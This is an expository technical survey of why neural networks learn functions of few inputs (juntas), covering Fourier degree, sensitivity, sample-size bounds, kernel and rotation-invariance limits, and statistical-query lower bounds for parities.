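# Why neural networks learn functions of few inputs more easily: theorems, experiments and limits

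## Sparse dependence, degree and sensitivity, and the two costs of learning

In many learning problems, the input is long but the answer depends on very little of it. *Learning Juntas* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2003) gives the example of a long DNA sequence and a property that depends only on a small, unknown part of it. In the simplest version, the input is a list of n coordinates, perhaps several thousand, and the answer depends on only three of them. The learner sees inputs with their correct answers but isn't told which three coordinates matter. Neural networks often learn such functions from far fewer examples than the length of the input would suggest, but training on some of them is extremely slow. Explaining how both can be true requires a few definitions, nearly all of which can be illustrated with one small function.

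### The majority of three bits

Let each coordinate x₁, …, xₙ be +1 or −1, and let a random input mean n independent fair coin flips. A coordinate is relevant if flipping it changes the output on at least one input. A function with at most k relevant coordinates is k-sparse; computer scientists also call it a k-junta. The running example is the majority of x₁, x₂ and x₃, which equals +1 when at least two of the three are +1. The other n − 3 coordinates do nothing. (The three could just as well sit at positions 17, 402 and 955.)

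This function has a short formula:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

When all three inputs are +1, the formula gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and when two are +1 and one is −1, it gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the result, which covers the other cases.

Each term in the formula is a parity, meaning a product of some set of the coordinates. A parity is +1 exactly when its set contains an even number of −1s. Every function of ±1 inputs can be written as a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way, called its Fourier expansion. O'Donnell (2021) derives it by interpolation. For each possible input a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 when x = a and 0 at every other input. Multiplying each product by the function's value at a and adding the results therefore gives the function, and multiplying out the factors and collecting terms gives its Fourier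 expansion. For the majority of three, the sum has eight such products.

The weight on a parity is the average, over random inputs, of the function times that parity. When outputs are ±1, this is the share of inputs on which the two agree minus the share on which they disagree. The bit x₁ agrees with the majority on six of the eight settings of the three bits, so its weight is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The triple product agrees on only two, so its weight is −1/2. The products of two bits agree half the time, so their weights are zero. A learner can estimate any of these weights from examples, and a non-zero weight reveals relevant coordinates because, as Mossel and colleagues show, every coordinate in that parity must be relevant.

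Degree is the size of the largest parity with a non-zero weight, so the majority of three has degree 3. Average sensitivity is the expected number of single-coordinate flips that change the output at a random input. No single flip changes the majority in the two settings where all three bits agree, but in the other six, flipping either of the two matching bits does. The average sensitivity is therefore (6 × 2)/8 = 3/2.

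The expansion gives the same number. For a ±1-valued function the squared weights add up to 1, and average sensitivity is the average size of the parities when each counts in proportion to its squared weight. Here three quarters of the total sits on single bits and one quarter on the triple, and 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 3/2. (The lecture notes O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, put half at each level. That must be a slip, since three weights of 1/2 have squares adding up to 3/4.)

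Now keep the same three relevant coordinates and change only the rule.

| Rule on x₁, x₂, x₃ | Fourier expansion | Degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 only if all three are +1 | −3/4 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)/4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Majority | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2 | 3 | 3/2 |
| Parity | x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 |

All three functions are equally sparse and have equal degree, but they differ greatly in how hard they are to find. Someone who sees only x₁ can guess the majority correctly three times in four. Guessing the parity better than chance requires seeing all three inputs, which is why parity has a reputation for being slow to learn.

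A k-sparse function has degree at most k, and a ±1-valued function has average sensitivity at most its degree. Parity on k bits reaches the maximum of k for both. In the other direction, O'Donnell proves that a ±1-valued function of degree d has at most d·2^(d−1) relevant coordinates. Low average sensitivity does not limit the number of relevant coordinates in this way. The function that is +1 only when all n bits are +1 has n relevant coordinates, but its average sensitivity is n·2^(1−n), which is tiny for large n because the function is almost constant. Friedgut's junta theorem gives a weaker guarantee that a function of low average sensitivity agrees on most inputs with a sparse function, though the number of relevant coordinates in that sparse function can be exponential in the average sensitivity.

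Average sensitivity is not always reported in the same units. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) divides it by n in its experiments to compare inputs of different lengths. On 40-bit inputs, the resulting value is 0.0375 for the majority of three bits, 0.075 for the parity of three, and about 1/2 for a typical random function.

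### Examples and computing time

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated error, and time complexity is the number of computational steps it needs. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (Beretta, 2025) gives the usual formal definitions. A learner receives labeled inputs and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a function that disagrees with the true one on at most a fraction ε of fresh inputs. The learner learns a class of functions with S(n) samples and T(n) time if those amounts are enough, up to factors polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

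Learning a function of few inputs can require little information but a great deal of computation, as brute-force search shows. To find three relevant coordinates among 1,000, one can try all 166,167,000 triples and keep one that is consistent with the data. In general, finding k relevant coordinates among n this way takes roughly n^k steps. Doubling the input to 2,000 coordinates multiplies the number of triples by eight, to about 1.33 billion, but the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one triple rises only from about 27 to about 30. These counts don't show how much information a random example provides, or whether a better method could avoid most of the search.

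### The learners

A feedforward network passes its input through layers of simple units. With one hidden layer, it computes a sum of terms aⱼ·σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ). Hidden unit j takes a weighted sum of all n input coordinates, adds a constant bⱼ, applies a fixed non-linear function σ, and multiplies the result by aⱼ. Before training, nothing in this design favours one coordinate over another.

Such a network can represent sparse functions very cheaply, parity included. Take σ(t) = max(t, 0) and write s for x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Then on every ±1 input

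x₁x₂x₃ = −1 + σ(s + 3) − 2σ(s + 1) + 2σ(s − 1)

so three hidden units and a constant are enough, with zero weight on the other n − 3 coordinates. Whether training ever arrives at weights like these is a separate matter. To represent a function is to have suitable weights somewhere in the space of possible weights, and to learn it is to reach them from data at an affordable cost. Even the second notion needs some care. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, point out that a specially constructed network can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, and they therefore restrict their question to networks with ordinary, regular starting weights.

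A Transformer handles its input as a sequence of n items, which may be words or single bits. Its distinctive part is attention. For each position, the model computes a score for every position in the sequence, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the items' internal representations. The weights are computed anew for each input. If nearly all the weight falls on three positions, the average draws almost entirely on three of the n coordinates. Attention therefore seems well suited to sparse functions, although training may not place the weight on the relevant positions.

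Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both kinds of network. Starting from random weights, it repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes how the error on that batch would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Online SGD uses each example once, so with one example per step, the number of steps equals the number of examples. Ordinary training reuses a fixed training set, so many steps can draw on the same examples. Much of the theory concerns the online case, so its step counts are a weaker guide to how many examples ordinary training needs.

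The standard comparison is with kernel methods, which are linear learners on features fixed before they see any data. For ±1 inputs, the features might be all products of at most three coordinates, which number 166,667,501 when n = 1,000. The majority of three coordinates needs only four of these features, but a kernel method cannot adapt its features to the relevant coordinates. A neural network can change its hidden units during training, a process called feature learning.

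Every learner needs an inductive bias, a preference among functions that fit the training data equally well. If the inputs have 40 bits and the training set holds 1,000 distinct examples, more than a trillion inputs remain unseen, and any labelling of them gives a function that fits the training data perfectly. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe one way to make the preference exact, which is to draw a network's weights at random many times and keep only the draws whose functions fit the data. The remaining functions have the same relative probabilities as before any data was seen, so those that were more likely under random weights are still more likely. SGD does not select functions this way, and how closely its preferences match these is an empirical question.

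### Few coordinates and few directions

Some of the theory covers a broader kind of simplicity, in which the output depends on a few linear combinations of the coordinates, such as 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Statisticians call this a multi-index model. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, write it as f(x) = g(Lx), where the matrix L reduces the n coordinates to r numbers and g can be any function of those numbers. When r = 1, it is called a single-index model. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) gives a geometric definition for ±1-valued functions, in which replacing x by its projection onto some unknown low-dimensional subspace leaves the output unchanged. Dependence on few coordinates is the special case in which a few coordinate axes span the subspace, and *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory*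 (2026) calls it axis-aligned sparsity.

A function can depend on every coordinate but on only one direction. The majority of n bits is an example, because it depends only on their sum. So is the parity of n ±1 inputs, because the sum determines how many of them are −1. Depending on few directions therefore guarantees little when the inputs are bits. It becomes a natural notion when the inputs are Gaussian, meaning that each coordinate is an independent draw from the bell curve, because that distribution looks the same after any rotation. Abbe and colleagues note that a permutation of the inputs hides the relevant coordinates for bits, while a rotation does so for Gaussian inputs.

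Sample sizes that grow like n for learning directions and like log n for learning coordinates need not contradict each other, because a set of k coordinates is chosen from a finite list, while specifying r directions in n dimensions takes about n·r real numbers.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theorems in this field often rest on assumptions some way from practice, and Abbe and colleagues are unusually clear about this. Their general statement about how long SGD takes, for fully connected networks on bits or Gaussian inputs, is a conjecture. They prove it for Gaussian inputs and a representative class of functions, using two-layer networks with smooth activations and a modified SGD that trains one layer at a time and projects the weights after each step. They also simulate plain SGD on both layers at once, for a single function of 14 bits among 100 and a network of 300 hidden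 units. Their analysis treats k, the number of relevant coordinates, as a constant while n grows. This is common, but it can hide a factor such as 2^k that would dominate training time in practice.

Theorems can rule things out, because a lower bound can cover every learner of a given type at every input length. No collection of training runs could do that. A controlled experiment fixes the target function, so the experimenter knows which coordinates matter and can check whether the network found them. But the result applies only to the sizes, learning rates and training times that the experimenter tried. A network that has learned nothing after a day of training might have succeeded on the second day, and a run at one value of n doesn't show how the resources needed for learning grow with n.

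We don't know the true function for photographs or film reviews, so we can't list its relevant coordinates. Neighbouring pixels and words are also far from independent coin flips, and measuring sensitivity on text requires deciding what counts as a small change to a sentence. Bhattamishra and colleagues adapt the measure in this way for two collections of reviews labelled by sentiment. Such work can show that trained networks behave as they would if the task were sparse or of low sensitivity. Concluding that the task is sparse, and that the network learned it for this reason, is an inference, because other properties of natural data could produce the same behaviour.

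## Sample-size theorems: how few examples are enough, and for which learners

The simplest bound on sample complexity comes from counting candidates. Suppose the training answers contain no errors, and the learner goes through every k-sparse function of n bits and outputs one that agrees with all m examples. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad candidate agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If there are |H| candidates in all, the chance that even one bad candidate survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). That chance is no more than δ as soon as

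m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) presents this as a general tool. It works for any finite set of candidates and any distribution of inputs, as long as the training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

Specifying a k-sparse function with two output values means picking k of the n positions and an output for each of the 2^k settings of those bits. So |H| ≤ C(n,k)·2^(2^k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k positions from n. With three relevant bits among 1,000, an error of at most 5% and a confidence of 99%, the choice of positions contributes 18.9 to ln|H|, the choice of outputs contributes 5.5, and ln(1/δ) is 4.6. Dividing the sum by 0.05 gives 582 examples. With a million bits instead of 1,000, the result is 997.

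Adding relevant coordinates raises the sample-size bound far more than adding irrelevant ones. With ten relevant bits among 1,000, the positions contribute 54 and the rule contributes 710, which raises the bound to about 15,400 examples. Some of this increase is unavoidable. Even a learner that knows the ten positions needs about 2,400 random examples to get an arbitrary rule 95% right, because it must see about 90% of the 1,024 settings of those bits and guess the rest.

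This argument assumes a learner with unlimited time. Servedio notes that no known method for arbitrary input distributions is faster than brute force, which takes n^k steps.

### Estimating the Fourier weights

If a function has low degree, a learner can estimate its Fourier weights by averaging over the training examples, without testing candidate functions one by one. The low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan estimates the weight of every parity of at most d coordinates this way and outputs the weighted sum of those parities.

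For n = 1,000 and d = 3 there are 166,667,501 weights to estimate. Each estimate has a variance of up to 1/m, and the squared errors of the weights add up to the squared error of the function. Bringing the total below 0.05 therefore takes about 3.3 billion examples. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, give the algorithm's guarantee as (2n^d/ε)·ln(2n^d/δ) examples, where ε is now the squared error. (When the target is ±1-valued, the sign of the output is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.)

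Nearly all of this error comes from weights whose true value is zero. The majority of three bits has four weights of size 1/2, and the rest are zero. With 776 examples, the chance is at least 99% that all 166,667,501 estimates are within 1/4 of the truth, so the learner can identify the four nonzero weights and discard the rest. At n = 1,000,000, the same guarantee takes 1,439 examples. The number of examples grows this slowly because the probability that a given estimate is off by b or more falls like e^(−mb²/2), so squaring the number of parities only about doubles the examples needed.

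The same rounding method works for every ±1-valued function of three bits. Each weight of such a function is an average of eight numbers that are +1 or −1, so it is a multiple of 1/4. Rounding therefore recovers every weight exactly if the estimates are accurate to within 1/8, which takes about 3,100 examples at n = 1,000. More generally, the weights of a ±1-valued function of degree d are multiples of 2^(1−d), so rounding works for all such functions.

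Functions whose outputs can be anything between −1 and 1 are harder to learn. Such a function can have an enormous number of tiny Fourier weights, so a learner that discards small estimates might discard the function. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili limit this loss with an inequality that Bohnenblust and Hille proved in 1931. The inequality applies to functions of degree d with outputs in [−1, 1]. If the absolute value of each Fourier weight is raised to the power 2d/(d+1), the sum of the results stays below a number that depends on d but not on n. The squares of the weights always add up to at most 1, but a power slightly below 2 makes small weights contribute more to the sum. The inequality therefore limits both the number of weights above a threshold and the total squared weight below it.

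The resulting sample size grows only like ln(n/δ), whereas the older guarantee grew like n^d·ln n. But the other factors are large: for n = 1,000, d = 3, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the explicit formula gives at least 49 billion examples, even if the constant in the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality were as small as 1. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of examples grows with the length of the input, but it doesn't help in deciding how many to collect.

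Growth like log n is also the best possible. Across m examples, a binary coordinate can show only 2^m different patterns of values, so when m is below log₂ n, two of the n coordinates must agree in every example, and no learner can tell which of them determines the answer. *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck, 2022) proves a stronger lower bound, of order 2^d·log n, using random decision trees of depth d as the hard cases. The bound holds even if the learner chooses its own inputs and the target takes only two values. A decision tree reads one coordinate at a time, and each value it reads determines which coordinate it reads next, so a tree of depth d can involve 2^d − 1 different coordinates while reading only d of them on any single input.

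They also pointed out that the upper bound would nearly match the lower bound if the Bohnenblust–Hille constant grew only polynomially with the degree d. *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust–Hille constants on the Hamming cube* (Ivanisvili, 2026) proved that it grows at most like d^27, and *An m^2.943 Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube* (2026) lowers the exponent to 2.943. With either result, the part of the upper bound that depends only on d becomes d^O(d), while the corresponding part of the lower bound is 2^d.

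These results all assume that a small error is acceptable. Eskenazis and colleagues show that learning a bounded function of degree d exactly takes as many queries as there are possible weights, which is 166,667,501 in the running example. Functions with two output values don't need that many, because their weights can only take evenly spaced values.

### From low degree and low sensitivity to few coordinates

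We may have reason to expect a function to have low degree or low sensitivity without any reason to expect it to be sparse. Several theorems connect these properties to sparsity through the influence of a coordinate. For a ±1-valued function, this is the probability that flipping the coordinate changes the output at a random input. The influences of all the coordinates add up to the average sensitivity.

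Nisan and Szegedy (1994) proved that a two-valued function of degree d has at most d·2^(d−1) relevant coordinates. *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables* (Wellens, 2019) sketches their argument. If xⱼ is relevant, subtracting the function with xⱼ = −1 from the function with xⱼ = +1 gives a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d − 1, which is non-zero on at least a fraction 1/2^(d−1) of inputs. Each relevant coordinate therefore has an influence of at least 1/2^(d−1). Since the influences add up to at most d, there can be at most d·2^(d−1) relevant coordinates.

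For degree 3, the limit is 12 coordinates. Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, construct a degree-3 function that depends on 10, so the theorem is close to exact for that degree. They also replace the factor d/2 in front of 2^d with the constant 6.614. Wellens later lowered the constant to 4.394, according to *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (2026). With that constant, the bound improves on the original theorem from degree 9 upwards.

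The fact about non-zero polynomials also tightens the counting bound when the inputs are fair coin flips. Two different functions of three bits differ by a polynomial of degree at most 3, so they disagree on at least one eighth of all inputs. A wrong candidate therefore matches all m examples with probability at most (7/8)^m, and 218 examples are enough to single out the right function among all functions of three bits out of 1,000. The earlier figure of 582 allowed 5% error but held for every input distribution.

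Low sensitivity at every input gives a similar guarantee. Simon proved in 1983 that a two-valued function has at most s·4^s relevant coordinates if, at every input, at most s single-coordinate flips change the output, as *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) recounts. If only the average sensitivity A is low, Friedgut's theorem still guarantees a sparse approximation. For two-valued functions, *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* (2022) states that this approximation depends on 2^O(A/ε) coordinates, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which it may disagree with the original function.

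The exponent limits how useful this theorem is. For the majority of three bits, A is 3/2, so at ε = 0.05 the ratio A/ε is 30. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the theorem would guarantee only a function of about a billion coordinates. For some functions, an exponential is necessary. The tribes function divides the bits into small groups and outputs +1 if every bit in at least one group is +1. Its average sensitivity is only of order log n, but *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) cites a result that any good approximation to it must depend on at least order n/log n coordinates.

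Additional structure can remove the exponential. A threshold function outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) shows that the number of coordinates needed to approximate one is at most A² times a polynomial in 1/ε.

Without the restriction to two output values, low degree no longer forces sparsity. The average (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n has degree 1, stays between −1 and 1, and depends on every coordinate. It is also almost constant for large n, which suggests that an approximate version might survive. Dinur, Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell proved one in 2007. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, describe their result, by which every bounded function of degree d is ε-close to a function of 2^O(d)/ε² coordinates. It follows that some coordinate has a noticeable influence,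 but the guaranteed amount shrinks exponentially with d. (For functions with more than two values, influence means the average squared change when the coordinate flips, divided by four for outputs in [−1, 1].)

Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that this exponential loss is unnecessary. Turturean (2026) proved the conjecture in November 2026, in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, by showing that every function of degree at most d with outputs in [−1, 1] has a coordinate of influence at least c·V^(5/2)/d^6, where V is the function's variance and c is about 0.00008. An AI research system running a non-public Anthropic model found the proof, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Mathematicians already knew the conjecture held for functions with two output values. The original motive was quantum computing, where the theorem rules out a large class of quantum speed-ups on random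 inputs, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any input, one can assign non-negative weights to the coordinates, totaling at most π²d², so that flipping any set of coordinates changes the output by no more than the set's total weight. The bound on the total does not depend on n. Turturean then turns the function into two-valued ones by asking whether its output exceeds a given level, shows that some coordinate must have influence if the total weight is low on both sides of the level, and combines the results across levels. Blanc and colleagues note that the proof uses the degree only to bound the total weight, so any bounded function with low total weight has an influential coordinate, whatever its degree.

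Someone who can look up coordinates one at a time could repeatedly read the most influential remaining one and fix its value. For most inputs, the number of look-ups needed to approximate the output depends on the degree and the desired accuracy but not on n. The coordinates may differ from one input to the next, as in a decision tree, so this is a looser kind of sparsity than dependence on one fixed set. The guaranteed influence is also tiny. For the majority of three bits, it is about one ten-millionth, while the true value is 1/2.

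Influence is also hard to observe from random examples alone. Measuring it directly requires pairs of inputs that differ in a single coordinate, and random 1,000-bit inputs almost never form such pairs. Each bit of a parity has the greatest possible influence, yet knowing that bit alone gives no information about the output.

| Result | Condition | Conclusion | Output values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nisan and Szegedy | degree d | at most d·2^(d−1) relevant coordinates | two only |
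| Simon | sensitivity at most s at every input | at most s·4^s relevant coordinates | two only |
| Friedgut | average sensitivity A | close to a function of 2^O(A/ε) coordinates | two only; *Influence as soft sparsity* has a version for monotone real-valued functions |
| Dinur and colleagues | degree d | close to a function of 2^O(d)/ε² coordinates | any bounded range |
| Turturean | degree d | some coordinate has influence of at least c·V^(5/2)/d^6 | any bounded range |

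### Learners that cannot use sparsity

Kernel methods gain almost nothing from the fact that only three coordinates matter. After training on m examples, a kernel method outputs a weighted sum of m functions, one for each training input. The labels determine the weights but not the functions. Every possible output therefore lies in an m-dimensional space that does not depend on the target.

If the target is the parity of three unknown coordinates among 1,000, there are 166,167,000 candidates. They are mutually orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero. On average over these parities, a space of m dimensions captures at most a fraction m/166,167,000 of the squared size. The average squared error is therefore at least 1 − m/166,167,000, so halving it takes at least 83 million examples. For parities of d coordinates among n, the requirement grows like n^d. These bounds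 hold for every kernel chosen without knowledge of the target.

Majority has three quarters of its squared weight on single bits, which a linear learner can fit with a number of examples proportional to n. The sign of this linear part, x₁ + x₂ + x₃, equals majority on every input. The n³ barrier applies only to the remaining quarter of the weight and to targets such as parity, which have no weight on anything smaller than a triple.

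Some learners make the same predictions if all the training and test inputs are rotated in the same way. Ng (2004), in *Feature Selection, L1 vs. L2 Regularization, and Rotational Invariance*, proved that such a learner can need a number of examples proportional to n, the number of input coordinates, even when the label depends only on whether one coordinate exceeds a threshold. Logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute sizes of its weights needs a number that grows only like log n when few coordinates matter.

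A learner of this kind treats the first coordinate axis as no more likely than any other direction, so it has to find one direction among all those in n-dimensional space. With m examples and m < n, a rotation can leave every training input in place while moving everything perpendicular to them. When all inputs have the same length, as ±1 inputs do, the learner's prediction for a new input can therefore depend only on the part of that input that lies in the space spanned by the training inputs. That space contains, on average, a fraction m/n of each coordinate axis, measured by squared length. With 1,000 examples and a million coordinates, the fraction is 0.1%, so the prediction can hardly depend on the one coordinate that matters.

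Ng's result covers ordinary feedforward networks that start from independent Gaussian weights and train by gradient descent. Rotating the inputs has the same effect as rotating the first layer's starting weights the opposite way, which leaves their Gaussian distribution unchanged. Penalising the sum of squared weights also preserves this symmetry. Such a network therefore can't learn a three-bit function of a million inputs from the 997 examples that suffice in principle. It needs on the order of a million examples, which is far fewer than the n³ that a kernel method needs for a three-bit parity on n inputs.

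The lower bound no longer applies if some part of the learner treats the coordinate axes as special. This can be a penalty on the absolute sizes of the first layer's weights, a Transformer that reads each coordinate as a separate item, or an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Avoiding the lower bound doesn't by itself guarantee that a logarithmic number of examples is enough.

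### Sample bounds for networks

Bach (2017), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, proved that for networks with one hidden layer and an unlimited number of units, the number of examples needed can grow only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant input coordinates. This holds when the learner minimises its training error subject to a limit on the total size of the output weights and a limit on the sum of the absolute values of each hidden unit's input weights.

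The choice of penalty matters because it controls how well a single unit can fit pure noise. When a linear unit on n input bits is fitted to m examples with random ±1 labels, its best average agreement with the labels depends on how its weights are limited. If the absolute weights sum to at most 1, the best agreement is about √(2 ln(2n)/m), because the unit does best by putting all its weight on the coordinate that happens to correlate most strongly with the labels. If the squared weights sum to at most 1, the unit can combine small chance correlations across all the coordinates, and the best agreement is about √(n/m). With m = 1,000, increasing n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the first value from 0.12 to 0.17 and the second from 1 to 32.

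Such a penalty helps when the relevant inputs are few. Many functions use all their inputs but combine them a few at a time. *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) gives sample sizes for these functions. The target is a composition of simpler functions, the observed outputs contain noise, and the learner fits a deep network with a limited number of non-zero weights. If each simpler function has at most t inputs and is Lipschitz (its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input), the squared error with m examples shrinks like m^(−2/(2+t)), up to logarithmic factors.

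Ignoring constants, learning a generic Lipschitz function of 100 inputs to a squared error of 0.01 takes 10^102 examples, since t = 100 and m^(−2/102) must equal 0.01. If the function is built entirely from pieces with two inputs, the exponent is −1/2 and 10^4 examples are enough. A function of three relevant inputs among 100 needs 10^5. The constants could undo much of this improvement in practice, because an error in an early piece passes through all the later ones. Fifty successive pieces that each double small differences would magnify it by about 10^15. The rate also treats n as fixed, so it doesn't show how the number of examples grows as irrelevant coordinates are added.

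Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so Schmidt-Hieber's restriction on the number of non-zero weights does not describe them. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) instead measure a network's complexity by the size of its weights. For each layer, they take the square root of the sum of squared weights, adjusted for the constants that each unit adds, and they require the product of these values over all layers to be at most K. The network can then have any width. They find that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the function's individual pieces, but not with the total number of inputs.

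Their formulas also show that the number of levels in a composition enters the exponent of the required budget K, an effect that Schmidt-Hieber's rate leaves in the constants. Again ignoring constants, their general construction needs a budget of about 10^851 to approximate a Lipschitz function of 100 inputs to within 0.1 everywhere. If the function is a binary tree of two-input pieces, seven levels are enough to combine 100 inputs, and the budget drops to about 10^42. A single two-input piece needs only 10^6. A deep composition of very simple pieces can therefore still require an enormous budget under this guarantee. These are upper bounds, so a better construction might need much less.

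### Compositional sparsity as a general explanation

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, meaning that it is a composition of polynomially many pieces, each with at most a small constant number of inputs. The proof converts a program that runs in polynomial time into a circuit with polynomially many logic gates, each of which reads only a few earlier values. Danhofer and colleagues argue that deep networks succeed because they can exploit this structure.

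The theorem is true, but it also covers functions that no known algorithm can learn efficiently, so the property it establishes can't explain why neural networks succeed on some of the functions it covers. Danhofer and colleagues themselves cite a 1986 result of Goldreich and others on this limit. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, on which much of cryptography relies), then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all functions computed by circuits of a certain polynomial size. This holds however the learned function is represented, including as a neural network.

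The obstacle is finding the function, not a shortage of examples. Consider circuits with 100 input bits and 10,000 gates, where each gate applies any of the 16 two-input rules to two earlier values. There are at most (16 × 10,100²)^10,000 such circuits, so by the counting bound, about 4.2 million examples are enough to guarantee 95% accuracy for any circuit that fits them all. This class could easily include a cryptographic function, which the examples would determine almost completely without giving anyone a practical way to find it.

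Danhofer and colleagues grant that an efficient representation does not guarantee efficient learning. They suggest that real tasks come with further help, such as network architectures that restrict which inputs each unit receives, or training data that includes intermediate steps. That is reasonable, but it means the further help accounts for much of why these tasks can be learned efficiently. Their approximation theorem has a related limitation, since it uses a deep network whose connections copy the structure of the target, which a learner would first have to discover.

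The sample bounds for networks make a similar assumption about training. Bach's guarantee applies to the solution of an optimisation problem, and he notes that one step in solving it, finding the best hidden unit to add, may be intractable. Schmidt-Hieber's bound includes a term for the gap between the learner's training error and the lowest training error that any allowed network could reach. If gradient descent stalls on a parity, that term stays large no matter how many examples there are.

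## Computational lower bounds: why finding the relevant inputs is slow

Parities make it easy to measure the gap between the number of examples and the computing time needed to learn a function. Suppose the label is the product of five unknown coordinates among 1,000. There are about 8.25 × 10^12 sets of five, so about 43 bits identify the right one. Every wrong parity disagrees with the label on half of all inputs, so by the earlier counting argument, there is less than a 1% chance that any wrong parity fits all of 50 examples.

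Checking the candidates is the slow part. With five relevant coordinates, a computer that checks a billion candidates per second needs a little over two hours. With ten, 85 examples are enough, but the same computer would need about eight million years.

When the target is a parity, a rough guess at the relevant coordinates does not help a learner find a better one. If the relevant coordinates are 1 to 5 and the learner guesses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, the parity of the guessed coordinates agrees with the label exactly half the time, as it would if none of them were correct. This is because, when the parities of two different sets are multiplied, every shared coordinate appears twice and cancels, since its square is 1. At least one unshared coordinate remains, and flipping it flips the sign of the product, so the product is +1 and −1 equally often and its average is zero.

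### Learning from averages

Kearns's statistical query model turns this fact into a lower bound. A learner in this model chooses a function q(x, y) of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over all examples, accurate to within τ. The learner never sees individual examples, and an adversary may choose the error in each average.

Gradient descent gets its information in much the same way. The gradient for one weight is an average over examples of some function of the input and the label. Computing it on a batch of B examples gives the true average with a random error of order 1/√B. One training step is therefore like one query for each weight in the network. (With squared error, the label enters only as a multiplier, which makes these correlational queries, a type that matters for the theorems on gradient descent.)

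Any query about a parity can be written as q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x), where y is the label. The average of a(x) is the same whichever parity is the target. The average of y·b(x) is the Fourier weight of b on the target set. The squared weights of b add up to at most 1, so this average can exceed τ in size for at most 1/τ² candidate sets. If an adversary always answers with the average of a(x), the answer is within the permitted error for all the other candidates, so the learner eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates per query.

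With τ = 0.1, each query eliminates at most 100 candidates, so finding the five coordinates takes about 82 billion queries. In general, at a fixed tolerance, the search takes on the order of n^k queries. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this bound with the roughly k·log n examples that determine the answer. For majority, 1,000 queries are enough, one for the weight on each single coordinate.

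More accurate answers reduce the number of queries, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the number of queries times the examples per query is still at least the number of candidates. A network with a million weights, trained on batches of 1,000, processes a billion weight-example pairs per step. By this rough estimate, the five-coordinate parity needs at least 8,000 steps and a ten-coordinate one at least 260 trillion. A wider network can reduce the number of steps but not the total computation.

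The adversary is the least realistic part of the model. Sampling errors on a real batch are random, and a precise gradient on a few examples contains details of those examples. The bound therefore doesn't cover networks specially constructed to use such details to emulate other algorithms. The bound also depends on the inputs being fair coin flips. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) shows that the bound fails when a learner can take averages under several input distributions.

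### Gaussian elimination, and why noise defeats it

Without label noise, there is a fast way to learn parities. Write each −1 as 1 and each +1 as 0. A product of signs then becomes a sum modulo 2, and every example becomes a linear equation:

s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₙbₙ = y (mod 2)

Here the b's are the input bits, and the unknown sᵢ is 1 if coordinate i belongs to the parity and 0 otherwise. With 1,010 random examples, the 1,000 unknowns have a unique solution with probability above 99.9%. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, takes on the order of m·n² steps to find it (*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, 2026). That is about a billion bit operations, whether the parity has five coordinates or 500.

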